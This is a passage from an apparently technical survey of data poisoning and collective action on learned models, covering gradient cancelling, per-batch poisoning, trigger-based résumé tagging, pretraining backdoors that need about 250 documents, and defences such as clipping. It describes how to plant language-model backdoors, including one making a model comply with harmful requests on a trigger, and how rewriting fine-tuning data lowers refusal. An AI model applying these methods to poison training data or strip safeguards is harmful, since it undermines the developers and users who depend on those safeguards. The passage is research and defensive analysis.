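With a convex loss, an agent that cancels the average gradient at θ* knows that θ* minimises the training loss. With a neural network, a zero gradient does not guarantee this, and even if θ* is a minimiser, training may end at a different one. Suppose a model estimates a mean as the product of two parameters, u·v, using the squared loss. The clean mean is 1, training starts at the clean model (1, 1), and the agent's data raise the mean of the training set to 2. The average gradient is zero at the target, (1, 2), but also at every other point on the curve uv = 2. Gradient descent with small steps ends at about (1.41, 1.41), which gives the estimate the agent wanted but is 0.72 from the target parameters.

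The reachability condition of Lu and colleagues is only that the gradient is zero, though they mention that one could add requirements on curvature or stability. For neural networks, their thresholds are therefore necessary but may not be sufficient, so experiments are needed to show how far the theory applies.

### Gradient cancelling on image networks

Lu and colleagues tested gradient cancelling, which adjusts the agent's points to shorten the leftover gradient at the target, on four networks. They made each target by shifting the clean network's parameter vector in a harmful direction, by at most half its original length. They then trained on the clean data and the agent's points together and measured how many percentage points of accuracy were lost. The last column gives the result for TGDA, the earlier attack that works on the nested problem.

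| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy | Target's loss | Cancelling, 2.9% share | Cancelling, 9.1% share | Cancelling, 50% share | TGDA, 2.9% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.04% | 20.03 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 1.50 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 99.13% | 24.78 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 1.11 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 21.69 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 5.54 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65% | 24.77 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 4.42 |

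With about 1,050 added images (ε = 3%), ResNet-18 lost 13.73 points under gradient cancelling, or 63% of what the target would have lost. It lost 5.54 points under the earlier method. The gap almost disappeared when the attacker controlled half the training set, with losses of 18.33 points under gradient cancelling and 17.21 under the earlier method. Better optimisation therefore mattered most when the attacker controlled a small share of the data.

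The ResNet-18 runs in which the attacker controlled 2.9% of the training data cannot have reached the target. Lu and colleagues' preferred threshold for reaching that target is ε = 1.29, or 56% of the data, and even their more conservative ten-class formula gives roughly 25%. The attack did its harm by producing a model other than the target, as it had with logistic regression.

In a separate test on MNIST, Lu and colleagues measured the gradient directly. They gave the attacker as many points as there were clean ones and chose targets whose thresholds were above that amount. The remaining gradient shrank but never reached zero, as the theory predicts.

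Clipping the poisoned images to the range of the clean data weakened the attack here too. On MNIST, when the attacker controlled 2.9% of the training set, clipping reduced the drop in accuracy from 6.10 to 3.25 points for the fully connected network and from 9.55 to 5.87 for the convolutional one. When the attacker controlled half the training set, the convolutional network lost 13.32 points instead of 23.80.

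### Choosing new data at every training step

In gradient cancelling, the attacker chooses its data before training starts. Bouaziz and colleagues instead let the attacker adapt during training, as gradient control assumes. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and let the attacker add images to each batch, the set of examples that the learner uses for one step. These images made up between 1% and 48% of the batch.

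Before each step, the attacker sees the network's current weights and knows how the learner will update them. It does not see the clean images in the batch, but it uses other images from the same source to estimate the gradient they will produce. It then works out a harmful gradient and uses gradient inversion to find images with valid pixel values that roughly produce it.

With plain stochastic gradient descent, a 1% share was enough to make training diverge in three of four runs, leaving the network no better than guessing among the ten classes. The harmful gradient in these runs was designed to stay close to the honest ones. Two cruder choices, reversing the honest gradient and turning it sideways, only slowed training slightly at the same share.

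An attacker who could send gradients directly did more damage than one who had to express the attack as images. At a 1% share, all three kinds of harmful gradient reduced the undefended network's accuracy to about 10%, which is chance level.

The image attack did not reduce the network to chance level when the learner used Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients. The best validation accuracy was 67.1% without an attack, about 66% with a 1% share and between 61% and 63% with a 20% share. At a 20% share, however, the network needed 17 to 34 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy, compared with 4 on clean data. The attack also worked on small vision transformers, which Bouaziz and colleagues trained with an Adam-like method, but it succeeded less often and needed larger shares.

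Bouaziz and colleagues describe their setting as a worst case, and few attackers would see every intermediate model of a training run. Stopping training early also limited the damage. Their result is about breaking a model rather than steering it. A few very bad steps can make training diverge, whereas an agent with a target must cancel the clean gradient all the way to the target and then keep the model there.

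### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested a much narrower goal. They used 29,783 freelancers' résumés and trained DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to tag each one with up to ten software and IT skills. The collective chose a skill and wanted the model to assign that tag to any résumé containing a harmless formatting mark. The researchers varied the number of participants over more than 2,000 training runs.

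To measure success, they inserted the mark into all 4,783 test résumés and counted how often the model assigned the desired skill. They did not compare the model's parameters with a target.

When members could change both the text and the labels of their own résumés, the collective consistently succeeded with well under 0.5% of the data, or fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés. Members marked their text with a small dash that did not otherwise occur in the résumés. Whether they inserted it after every 10 words or every 50 made little difference.

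The collective needed more people when members could change only their text. In this version, people who already had the desired skill added the mark to their text. The model began to include the skill among its predictions once about 10% of the people with that skill took part. Because the three skills tested were not equally common, that 10% amounted to roughly 1%, 2% and 5% of the whole dataset. The collective could not reliably make the skill the model's top prediction.

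Hardt and colleagues suspected that the text-only strategy failed because other words in many résumés pointed almost unambiguously to another skill. To test this, they weakened those signals by replacing some of the training labels with random ones. The strategy then controlled the top prediction far more often. Longer training also helped the collective, because the model learned the association better with more passes through the data.

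For a classifier that always picks the most probable label, Hardt and colleagues prove that the success rate satisfies

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · Δ · ξ.

Here ξ is the probability that a clean record already carries the signal. Δ is at most 1 and limits how much more probable another label can be than the desired one on such records. (The full theorem also covers imperfect classifiers, and Hardt and colleagues corrected that part of the analysis in a 2024 revision.)

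Suppose one clean record in 100,000 carries the signal and Δ is 1. A 0.01% share then guarantees a success rate of 90%, because the collective's records outnumber the clean records that carry the signal ten to one. If the signal never occurs in the clean data, ξ is zero and any positive share is enough in theory. A real learner still needs enough examples to pick up the pattern, and the formula does not give that number.

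### The same number of documents for larger language models

The largest experiment on poisoning a language model's initial training tested the effect of the number of poisoned examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more training text, at about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into this text to create a backdoor meant to make the model produce nonsense after a certain trigger phrase.

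The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. The researchers measured its effect by the rise in perplexity after the trigger. A rise of 50 already means noticeably garbled text, and at the end of training, every model poisoned with 250 or 500 documents showed a rise of more than 200.

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the share that sufficed for the largest was about a twentieth of the share for the smallest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length used here.

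Larger models also learn more from each example, which might have hidden a dilution effect. But Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well. They then taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, using poisoned shares from 0.1% to 5%. The number of poisoned examples seen so far predicted success much better than the share did. More poisoned examples were needed when many of them arrived in the same batch, perhaps because the model then took fewer separate training steps on them.

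The pattern held in fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training on example conversations. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. In tests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples was again the main factor in the attack's success.

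That result is less surprising given the makeup of the fine-tuning data. The extra clean data consisted of harmless requests. The examples most directly opposed to the backdoor were harmful requests with refusals, and Souly and colleagues always included exactly as many of these as poisoned examples. Adding clean data therefore diluted the poisoned examples with material on other subjects but didn't change their ratio to the examples that directly opposed them.

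### Why a number can matter more than a share

The critical share a/(a + b) depends on a, the length of the clean gradient at the target. If the target differs from the clean model only on inputs that never occur in the clean data, a is close to zero, and so is the critical share. A constant number of points therefore need not conflict with a theory stated in shares, although a critical share fixed at 1% would require 100 times as many points when the dataset is 100 times as large.

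The agent's influence can depend on the number of documents it controls rather than their share of the training data. One example is a model with a single weight w that matters only when the trigger is present. The clean data never contain the trigger, so their gradient for w is zero. Each of the agent's documents adds the loss ½(w − 1)², w starts at 0, and the learner goes through the data once with a step size of 0.01. Each of the agent's documents then removes 1% of the remaining distance to 1. After 100 of them, 37% of the distance is left, after 250 it is 8%, and after 500 it is less than 1%, however many clean documents come in between.

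The share matters again if the clean data counteract the agent's documents even slightly. Suppose each clean document pulls w towards 0 with a millionth of the strength of one of the agent's documents. With 250 of the agent's documents, w ends at about 0.90 if there are 7 million clean documents, roughly the amount of text for the smallest model in the experiment, and at about 0.61 if there are 155 million, as for the largest. Souly and colleagues saw no comparable decline, but their experiments cannot rule one out for much larger datasets.

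The researchers found that the language-switching backdoor faded slowly when training continued on clean data alone. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, but they could not explain the pattern from three cases. A network uses the same parameters for many inputs, so training on clean text without the trigger can still change what the model does when the trigger appears.

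Under Hardt and colleagues' formula, the collective may need to control either a constant number or a constant share of the records. If k clean records contain the signal, the collective must contribute at most about Δk/(1 − S) records for a success rate of S. If k grows with the dataset, so does the size of the collective. If k stays at zero, the learner only has to detect the pattern. Hardt and colleagues also cite a 2021 proof by Manoj and Blum that a fixed number of points is enough to create a backdoor in two-class problems if the model has the capacity to memorise them.

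These results therefore do not show that a few hundred documents could produce an arbitrary target model. A backdoor specifies what the model does on rare inputs, and the clean data determines the rest of its behavior. Souly and colleagues' poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger, and in the fine-tuning experiments they also did about as well on standard tests as unpoisoned ones. To hold all 13 billion parameters at chosen values, an agent would have to counteract the gradient of the clean data in every direction where that data constrains them. To lower ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary photographs, where the clean data constrains the model closely, Lu and colleagues used a share of poisoned data more than 18,000 times as large as the smallest share that worked for a backdoor.

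The count of 250 also refers only to documents that enter training. Text published on the web first has to survive extraction, the removal of duplicates and quality filtering, which *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) models explicitly. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, or whether more complex behaviours would need more examples.

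### Editing a few influential examples

An agent can also try to change a model without showing it the desired behaviour. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to decide which existing training examples to edit and how. They approximated the curvature with a method that remains practical for large networks.

Their first test used a small residual network trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each of 200 test images and each of the ten labels, they made small changes to the 100 most influential training images, 0.2% of the data, and repeated the last of ten rounds of training. The probability of the chosen label rose in all 2,000 experiments, and the network predicted that label in 37% of them, up from 10% before the changes.

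The starting figure is 10% by design, because every image began with exactly one of the ten labels as its prediction. About three in ten attempts to introduce a new label succeeded. The edits sometimes also worked on a network with a different architecture, but usually with a weaker effect. Their effect also shrank when the network trained for longer on the edited data.

Results for language models were much weaker. Rosser and colleagues trained a model with 8 million parameters on about two million short children's stories and tried to make it predict one animal word where it would normally predict another, such as "cat" instead of "bee". They edited 100 stories, 0.16% of those used in the last 1,000 steps of training, and repeated those steps. The probability of the chosen word usually rose, and by more than that of other animal words, but the top prediction changed at only about 0.1% of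 the relevant positions.

The two tests differed in several ways at once. The language model was larger, its influence estimates were less accurate, and words cannot change by tiny amounts as pixels can. In another experiment, Rosser and colleagues trained a small transformer to encode text by shifting each letter a given number of places in the alphabet, then tried to make it use a different shift. In one case they show, the wanted shift gained more probability than any other, but the model gave the correct answer such a high probability that its output barely changed. The difficulty here is that the clean data cover the same kind of input and strongly favour another answer, whereas a trigger can be chosen so that it never appears in the clean data.

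### Reweighting data and rewriting it

Two studies from 2026 found that influence estimates poorly predict the effect of changing the weight of examples in a language model's fine-tuning data.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied whether models decline to answer questions that have no known answer. In four models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters, they picked the 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples with the highest or lowest influence on this behaviour. They doubled the weight of these examples or deleted them, then retrained. The effects were small and inconsistent, sometimes the opposite of what was predicted, and no more reliable than the effects of changing random examples. Other weights did not produce the expected pattern either.

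When Luo and colleagues kept the questions but rewrote the responses, the models' behaviour changed clearly and in the intended direction. Responses that declined to answer made the models decline more often, and responses that attempted an answer had the opposite effect. Rewriting the influential examples generally worked better than rewriting random ones. So the influence scores identified useful examples to rewrite, even though they were poor predictors of the effect of reweighting.

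The same experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model targeted its refusal of harmful requests. Rewriting influential examples to discourage refusal lowered the model's score on HarmBench, a standard test of such refusals, from 0.84 to 0.42, while rewriting random examples in the same way lowered it to 0.63. On another set of harmful prompts, rewriting random examples lowered the score almost as much as rewriting influential ones, to 0.35 and 0.33 respectively. Rewriting the influential examples to encourage refusal improved several safety scores, but it also lowered the score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals, from 0.52 to as low as 0.25.

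In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) tried to remove habits that models pick up in fine-tuning, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. They used several standard methods to find the examples that seemed responsible, then retrained without them. Most of the habits hardly changed. The finding is not settled, because a reader who attempted a quick replication reported in a comment on the post that removing bold type from the right examples did help. The reader also could not reproduce one of the original measurements.

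This makes influence estimates a poor guide for an agent who wants to predict how far its data will move a language model. The problem is more serious than in logistic regression, where the estimates get the size of effects wrong. But even if deleting examples has little effect, choosing their content may have a large one. An agent in the mixture model writes its own data, as Luo and colleagues did when they rewrote the responses.

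### The Wikipedia edits

Most of these experiments used data that researchers had written or altered for the purpose. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) instead studied a real campaign by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a small group of volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to relevant articles. The group had made 125 tracked edits to 115 pages, and Brazilek and colleagues wanted to know whether such edits influence language models.

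First they took 36 edited sections and paired each with a section of the same article on another subject. Using Llama 3.1 8B, they ranked the 72 sections by how closely their gradients aligned with those of various questions. For questions about animal welfare, edited sections filled 68% of the top five places. For other questions about the same companies and people, the share was 52%, which is about chance.

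They then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 118 edited sections and 118 random passages from Wikipedia, and estimated how much each document contributed to the model's predictions. In all five repetitions, the ten most influential documents for animal-welfare questions were edited sections, compared with four to six of the top ten for general questions. Sections with specific dates, organisations and commitments tended to have more influence than brief statements of position.

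In a third test, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model only on the edited sections and another only on the random passages. The first had a perplexity of 8.4 on animal-welfare text, compared with 12.4 for the second and 11.9 for the original model, so it predicted such text considerably better. According to the abstract, the test text was held out, but according to the methods section, they measured each model on the same two sets of text they had used for training. If so, part of the improvement could have come from the first model having already seen the test text.

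Brazilek and colleagues conclude that a small editing campaign measurably shapes how language models handle the topics it addresses, but their experiments support a narrower claim. The edits made up half of one fine-tuning set and all of another, whereas they would be a tiny fraction of a real training corpus. The random passages were about other subjects, so any writing on animal welfare might have produced the same results. They leave a comparison with such writing to future work. They also measured how well the models predict text, not what a chatbot would tell a user.

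The ranking methods can also mislead. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that standard influence methods often rank training text that shares words with the query above text that causes the behaviour. *Delta-Influence* (2024) found that leading methods often fail to trace a poisoned model's abnormal behaviour to the data responsible. A direct test of the campaign would be to train two models on a full corpus, one with the 125 edits and one without, and compare their answers.

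## When the clean data is unknown, contested or reacts to the model

To cancel the clean gradient at a target, an agent has to know that gradient. In their proofs, Hardt and colleagues compute it from a clean distribution P0. They assume that the agent knows P0 exactly, that nobody else is manipulating it, and that it stays the same whichever model the platform deploys. A group of workers on a large platform may be unable to rely on any of these assumptions.

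### Estimating the clean gradient from a sample

If the agent estimates the clean gradient at θ* with error e and chooses data to cancel the estimate, a gradient of (1 − α)e remains. Under strong convexity, the trained model is then at most (1 − α)‖e‖/μ from the target, so a small share does not magnify the error. In the mean example, an agent with a 1% share misses the target by 99% of its error in estimating the clean mean.

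That error shrinks as the agent sees more records. If individual clean values have a standard deviation of 5, a 1% group on a platform with 10,000 users can average 100 records, and its estimate is typically off by about 0.5. On a platform with a million users, the same share can average 10,000 records, and the typical error falls to 0.05.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, derive guarantees that a group can compute before anyone changes a record. As in the résumé experiment, the group wants a classifier to give a chosen label to records that carry a signal, but here the signal can come in several versions. Suppose n of the N users belong to the group and the classifier always picks the most frequent label. The group is then sure to win a version of the signal if

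(n/N)(p − 2R(n)) > ((N − n)/N)(Δ + 2R(n) + 2R(N − n)).

Here p is the fraction of the group's edited records that carry this version. Δ is the lead of the strongest rival label over the chosen one, measured on the members' original records. R(k) = √(log(1/δ)/(2k)) is an allowance for sampling error in k records, where δ is the accepted risk that an estimate's error exceeds the allowance. With δ = 0.001, the allowance is 0.019 for 10,000 records and 0.006 for 100,000. The guaranteed success rate is the fraction of records whose version the group wins, minus two more small allowances.

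In a simulation with a million car evaluations, a group tried to get certain SUVs rated "Poor". According to the guarantee, it needed about 10% of the users, but just under 5% were enough. Preventing an "Excellent" rating took about 3%, compared with about 10% under the guarantee. For that goal, the group also had to learn which other label was easiest to promote, so it set aside the records of 2,000 members. Using fewer records led to erratic choices, while using many more left too little data to compute the guarantee.

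The guarantees are so conservative that they can require a group to have members even when none are needed. "Excellent" was already the most common rating for these cars, so a group that wanted that rating would have succeeded without acting, yet the formula gave small groups no guarantee of success.

A larger sample of members does not help if they differ from everyone else. Gauthier and colleagues point out that people who join a campaign against SUVs probably own fewer of them, although their theorems assume that members are a random sample. In the mean example, if the members' values average 0.3 higher than other people's, the group ends up about 0.3 below its target no matter how many members it has.

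Some attackers can learn about the data distribution while they act. *Online Data Poisoning Attack* (2019) considers one who alters data points on their way to the learner and watches the model change. The paper shows that this attacker can do nearly as well as possible, even without fully knowing the distribution.

### Several groups editing the same data

If M groups act at once, with shares α1 to αM that add up to ᾱ, the platform trains on

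P = (1 − ᾱ)P0 + α1P1 + … + αMPM.

*Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) simulated the case of two groups. When both used the same signal to promote different labels, both lost much of their success.

Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, prove a bound that accounts for this. For a classifier that always picks the most probable label, the success rate of group c is at least

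1 − ξΔ(1 − ᾱ)/α_c − ω(ᾱ − α_c − β_c)/α_c.

The first subtracted term is the resistance of the clean data, much as in Hardt and colleagues' bound for one group. In the second, ω is the highest rate at which any other group's records carry group c's signal, and β_c is the combined share of the other groups that want the same label. Suppose a group and its only rival each control 1% of the data, and a fifth of the rival's records happen to carry the group's signal. The rival then lowers the guarantee by 20 percentage points, and a rival with 5% of the data would eliminate it.

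In this formula, an ally only means one fewer rival. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, a 2026 paper by many of the same researchers, also counts the support that allies add. Suppose four groups each hold 2% of the training data, every edited record carries its group's signal, and the clean data's resistance plus the allowance for sampling error equals 3% of the training set.

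- If all four attach the same label to the same signal, their combined 8% exceeds 3% and they succeed.
- If they use unrelated signals, each has only its own 2% and none has a guarantee.
- If they attach different labels to the same signal, none has a guarantee at any size, as long as the groups are equal and the clean data do not favour the label.

In the last case at most one group can win a given version of the signal, because the classifier assigns it only one label.

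The researchers computed the guarantees for 291,984 combinations of group sizes and labels, with four groups that together controlled 40% of 500,000 records. When all four wanted the same label and were of similar size, the average guarantee was 0.97. It was close to zero when groups of similar size wanted different labels. It was only 0.25 when one dominant group had three tiny allies, because the allies had too few records to compute a useful guarantee. The allies would presumably still have shared in the large group's success.

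To use the bound, a group has to know how much the others help or hinder it. It can assume that everyone else's share of the data works against it, which gives a valid but weak guarantee. A platform or trusted third party could instead publish the others' combined effect without revealing any one group's strategy.

Tests on trained classifiers mostly agreed with the theory. Two groups edited 30% of either a synthetic dataset or one built from US census records. The bound held in all 60 tests with gradient-boosted decision trees and in 58 of 60 with logistic regression, which fitted the data poorly in the two exceptions. But the bound was too weak to guarantee anything in 17 of the 60 configurations.

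### Members who make mistakes

*Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) studies coordination noise, which arises when some members of a group misread the instructions. It uses the same mixture, with the mistaken records as a second distribution. Its bound includes a penalty that grows with the ratio of mistaken to correct records, with how often the mistaken records carry the intended signal, and with how strongly they favour another label.

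In a repeat of the résumé experiment, members were supposed to insert a certain character after every 20 words, but some inserted the wrong one. When their résumés also got a random label, the success of a group with 0.5% of the data fell from nearly 100% to below 60% as mistakes became more common. The decline was much smaller when only the text was wrong. Putting the right character in the wrong places reduced success less than using the wrong character.

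A group with 0.25% of the data and a 10% error rate did better than one with 0.5% and a 40% error rate. The larger group had more members who got it right, about 60 compared with 45 among the 20,000 training résumés, so the larger group's mistaken records must have done harm.

The bound does not fully explain this. A résumé with the wrong character does not carry the signal, so the penalty would be zero for an ideal classifier. A language model may treat similar characters as partly the same signal. Karan and colleagues give this explanation for an earlier simulation in which two groups using different characters and different labels still ruined each other's success.

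### What carries over to distance from a target

All these bounds concern planted associations in classifiers, and none limits the distance between a trained model and a target θ*. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025), which is about platforms that train with differential privacy, uses that distance, but for a single collective.

The mixture itself carries over. With several groups, the condition for group 1 to reach its target is

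(1 − ᾱ) g_P0(θ*) + α1 g_P1(θ*) + … + αM g_PM(θ*) = 0,

so the group must cancel the other groups' gradients as well as the clean one. If the loss is strictly convex, there is only one minimum, and two groups with different targets cannot both reach them exactly.

In the mean example, suppose one group with a 1% share wants a mean of 1 and another with a 1% share wants −1. If the first submits 100, the second needs −200. The first then needs 300, the second −400, and so on without end. If the platform rejects values beyond ±100, the groups end up submitting 100 and −100, and the mean stays at 0. The first group would need a 2% share to hold the mean at 1, twice what it would need without a rival.

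Groups that share a target can also overshoot it, which does not happen when they plant the same label. If two groups with 1% each want a mean of 1 and each submits 100 without knowing about the other, the mean becomes 2, which is as far from the target as if neither had acted. Mistakes by members matter only through their effect on the average gradient, so errors that average out to zero do no harm. But if a tenth of a 1% group mistakenly submits 10 instead of 100, the mean is 0.91 instead of 1.

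### Data that react to the deployed model

A prediction can change the outcome it is about. A bank that considers an applicant risky may charge more interest, which makes a default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative and write D(θ) for the distribution of the data that arise once the model θ is in use, so each model has its own clean distribution. In their simulation of credit scoring, applicants shift the features they can change, such as the number of open credit lines, in proportion to the model's weights. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also includes inputs that attackers craft to fool a deployed model, since these depend on the model too.

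Platforms commonly respond by retraining, fitting each new model to the data that the last one induced. A model is stable if retraining on the data it induces returns the same model.

Whether retraining settles depends on how strongly the data react. Perdomo and colleagues measure the change in the data by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. The source has sensitivity s if moving the parameters by a distance d changes the data by at most sd. (They write ε for s and γ for μ.) Suppose the loss is strongly convex with constant μ and smooth with constant β, not only as the parameters move but also as the data points do. Then retraining converges to a single stable model if

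s < μ/β.

To see why, take two models at distance d. The data they induce differ by at most sd, so the average gradients at any given parameters differ by at most βsd. By strong convexity, the models trained on those two datasets are at most (sβ/μ)d apart. If sβ/μ is below 1, the gap shrinks in every round.

Strong convexity matters more here than with fixed data, because without it retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the loss yθ, where θ must lie between −1 and 1 and deploying θ makes every y equal to sθ. If the current θ is positive, retraining moves it to −1, then to 1, and it keeps alternating forever, however small s is.

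### The gradient an agent must cancel under feedback

Now let an agent supply the same chosen data P′ in every round. The learner trains on (1 − α)D(θ) + αP′, where θ is the model currently in use. The target is stable if

(1 − α)h + α g_P′(θ*) = 0,

where h is the average gradient at θ* over D(θ*), the clean data that the target model would itself induce. The clean data available today come from a different model and may give the wrong gradient.

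In the mean example with feedback, suppose the clean mean is always half the deployed estimate, and 1% of the points sit at 100. The estimate starts at 0 and is 1 after the first round, as it would be with fixed data. This raises the clean mean to 0.5, so the next estimate is 0.99 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.495. With opposite feedback, the clean mean is minus half the deployed estimate.

| Retraining round | No feedback | Clean mean = half the estimate | Clean mean = minus half the estimate |
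|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.74 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.86 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.92 | 0.69 |
| Limit | 1 | 1.98 | 0.67 |

The limits are 1/(1 − 0.495) and 1/(1 + 0.495). Perdomo and colleagues give a similar formula for a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, in which feedback changes a coefficient from m to m/(1 − s).

To get a mean of exactly 1, an agent must plan for a clean mean of 0.5 under the first kind of feedback, so its points should average 50.5. Under the second kind, the clean mean at the target would be −0.5, so the points must average 149.5. If the platform rejects values above 10, the critical share is 5.3% of the data when the feedback helps the agent and 14.3% when it opposes the agent, compared with 10% when the clean data is fixed.

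Feedback also amplifies mistakes. Suppose a gradient of length r remains at θ* on the data that θ* induces. The agent's points do not react to the model, so the mixture has a sensitivity of at most (1 − α)s. Retraining from θ* moves the model by at most r/μ in the first round, and each later move is smaller than the one before by a factor of at least (1 − α)sβ/μ. Adding up the moves puts the stable model within

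r/(μ − (1 − α)sβ)

of the target, provided the denominator is positive. An agent who ignores the helpful feedback and submits 100 leaves a gradient of 0.495 at the target. The formula gives 0.495/0.505 = 0.98, which is exactly how far the estimate ends up from 1.

Nobody can observe D(θ*) until the platform deploys a model close to θ*. If the reaction is linear, as in the example, the agent could work out the slope from two deployed models and the clean means that followed them. More complicated reactions would take more observations, and the agent would have to extrapolate if the target is unlike any earlier model.

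The learner may also anticipate the reaction. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that a stable model can have the highest loss of any model on the data it induces. It proposes that the learner first estimate how the data react and then minimise the loss on the data that its own model will produce. Anticipating the reaction does not necessarily protect the learner from the agent. If the spread of the clean data stays constant, such a learner would settle at 3.88 in the example with helpful feedback, almost twice as far from 0 as one that only retrains. The clean data there move half as far as the estimate, so a large estimate causes little loss on them. With opposite feedback, the learner would settle at 0.45, compared with 0.67 for one that only retrains.

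Sometimes the model's predictions also determine which outcomes the platform observes. A lender, for example, learns whether people repay only if it gives them a loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining on the observed outcomes alone can undermine the guarantee of convergence. The paper's alternative objective keeps the learner within a bounded distance of the true stable model. To steer a learner that uses only observed outcomes, an agent would have to cancel the gradient over the records that the target model accepts.

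*On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) studies a setting where the data reacts to the learner's policy and an adversary arbitrarily corrupts a share of it. The learner estimates gradients in a way that resists outliers, and it converges to an approximately stable policy. The bound on its error is proportional to the square root of the corrupted share, so it doubles when the share rises from 1% to 4%.

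### Generative models that train on their own selected outputs

Feedback is especially direct when a generative model trains on its own outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) studies a platform that shows users several outputs, lets them pick one, and trains the next model on the picks. A fraction φ of users are malicious and choose by a different reward, perhaps on behalf of a competitor. The model is still guaranteed to move toward what honest users like best if the honest and malicious rewards are positively correlated, but not if they are negatively correlated.

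Even then, a small minority may fail to stop the model. Suppose there are only two possible outputs, A and B, and users choose from a very large number of samples. An honest user is three times as likely to pick any given copy of A as a copy of B, and a malicious user has the reverse preference. If p is the current probability of A, Wei and Zhang's update rule gives

p_next = p · [3(1 − φ)/(1 + 2p) + φ/(3 − 2p)].

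When less than 25% of users are malicious, the model ends up producing only A, even though the preferences are directly opposed. Between 25% and 75%, the share of A in its outputs settles at p = 1.5 − 2φ, where φ is the malicious share of users, so A makes up 90% of outputs when 30% of users are malicious and half when 50% are. Above 75%, the model ends up producing only B.

Wei and Zhang conclude that mixing real data into every round is not a sufficient remedy on its own. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the honest users' average reward, and a negative correlation pushes this bound below the reward of the real data. Harm is therefore possible, but the theorem does not prove that it occurs. The possible loss shrinks as the proportion of real data rises.

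## What the learner can change to limit the shift

A learner cannot control the agent's target, but it can raise the critical share by limiting how much each data point or user influences the model. It can also delete suspicious points, add noise during training, and calculate how far any permitted data could have shifted the model.

### How hard one point can pull

A platform can start by rejecting extreme inputs. Keeping the poisoned digits within the clean images' range roughly halved the damage from gradient cancelling at a 2.9% share. This limit does no harm with pixels, which have a natural range, but with data such as incomes it also removes the records of honest people with unusual values. Because the limit applies to every point, it still constrains an agent who knows about it.

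Gradient clipping limits how strongly the agent's data can pull the model. At each step, the learner computes the gradient on every training point and shortens any gradient longer than a threshold C to length C, without changing its direction. The average gradient of the agent's points therefore cannot be longer than C, whatever the agent submits. If the clean data's average clipped gradient at the target has length a′, the agent must control at least a share a′/(a′ + C) of the training data to hold the model there.

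When the learner is estimating a mean, clipping produces Huber's estimator. In regression, clipping also limits the influence of points with extreme inputs, which Huber's method does not do.

How much clipping raises the critical share depends on how widely the honest data are spread. Suppose honest values are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the agent wants an estimate of 1. The agent needs 10% of the data when the clipping threshold C is 9, and 43% when C is 1. But if honest values are spread evenly between −10 and 10, the agent needs 9.1% at every threshold up to 9, because lowering the threshold weakens the agent's pull on the estimate and the honest data's pull in the same proportion.

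Clipping can also reduce the influence of an honest minority. If 90% of people report 0 and 10% report 10, the mean is 1, but clipping with C = 1 lowers the estimate to 0.11, whether the reports of 10 come from an agent's accounts or from honest people.

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) tested clipping on a linear model that distinguishes dresses from coats. The attacker added up to 40 points for every 100 clean ones, or 28.6% of the training data. When these points had randomly flipped labels, the model lost 2.8% of its accuracy in ordinary training and 1.1% with clipping. Under an optimised attack, it lost 17.8% without clipping. Moderate clipping thresholds did not reduce that loss, and a tighter one increased it to 21.7%. Hong and colleagues call the optimised attack strong but unrealistic.

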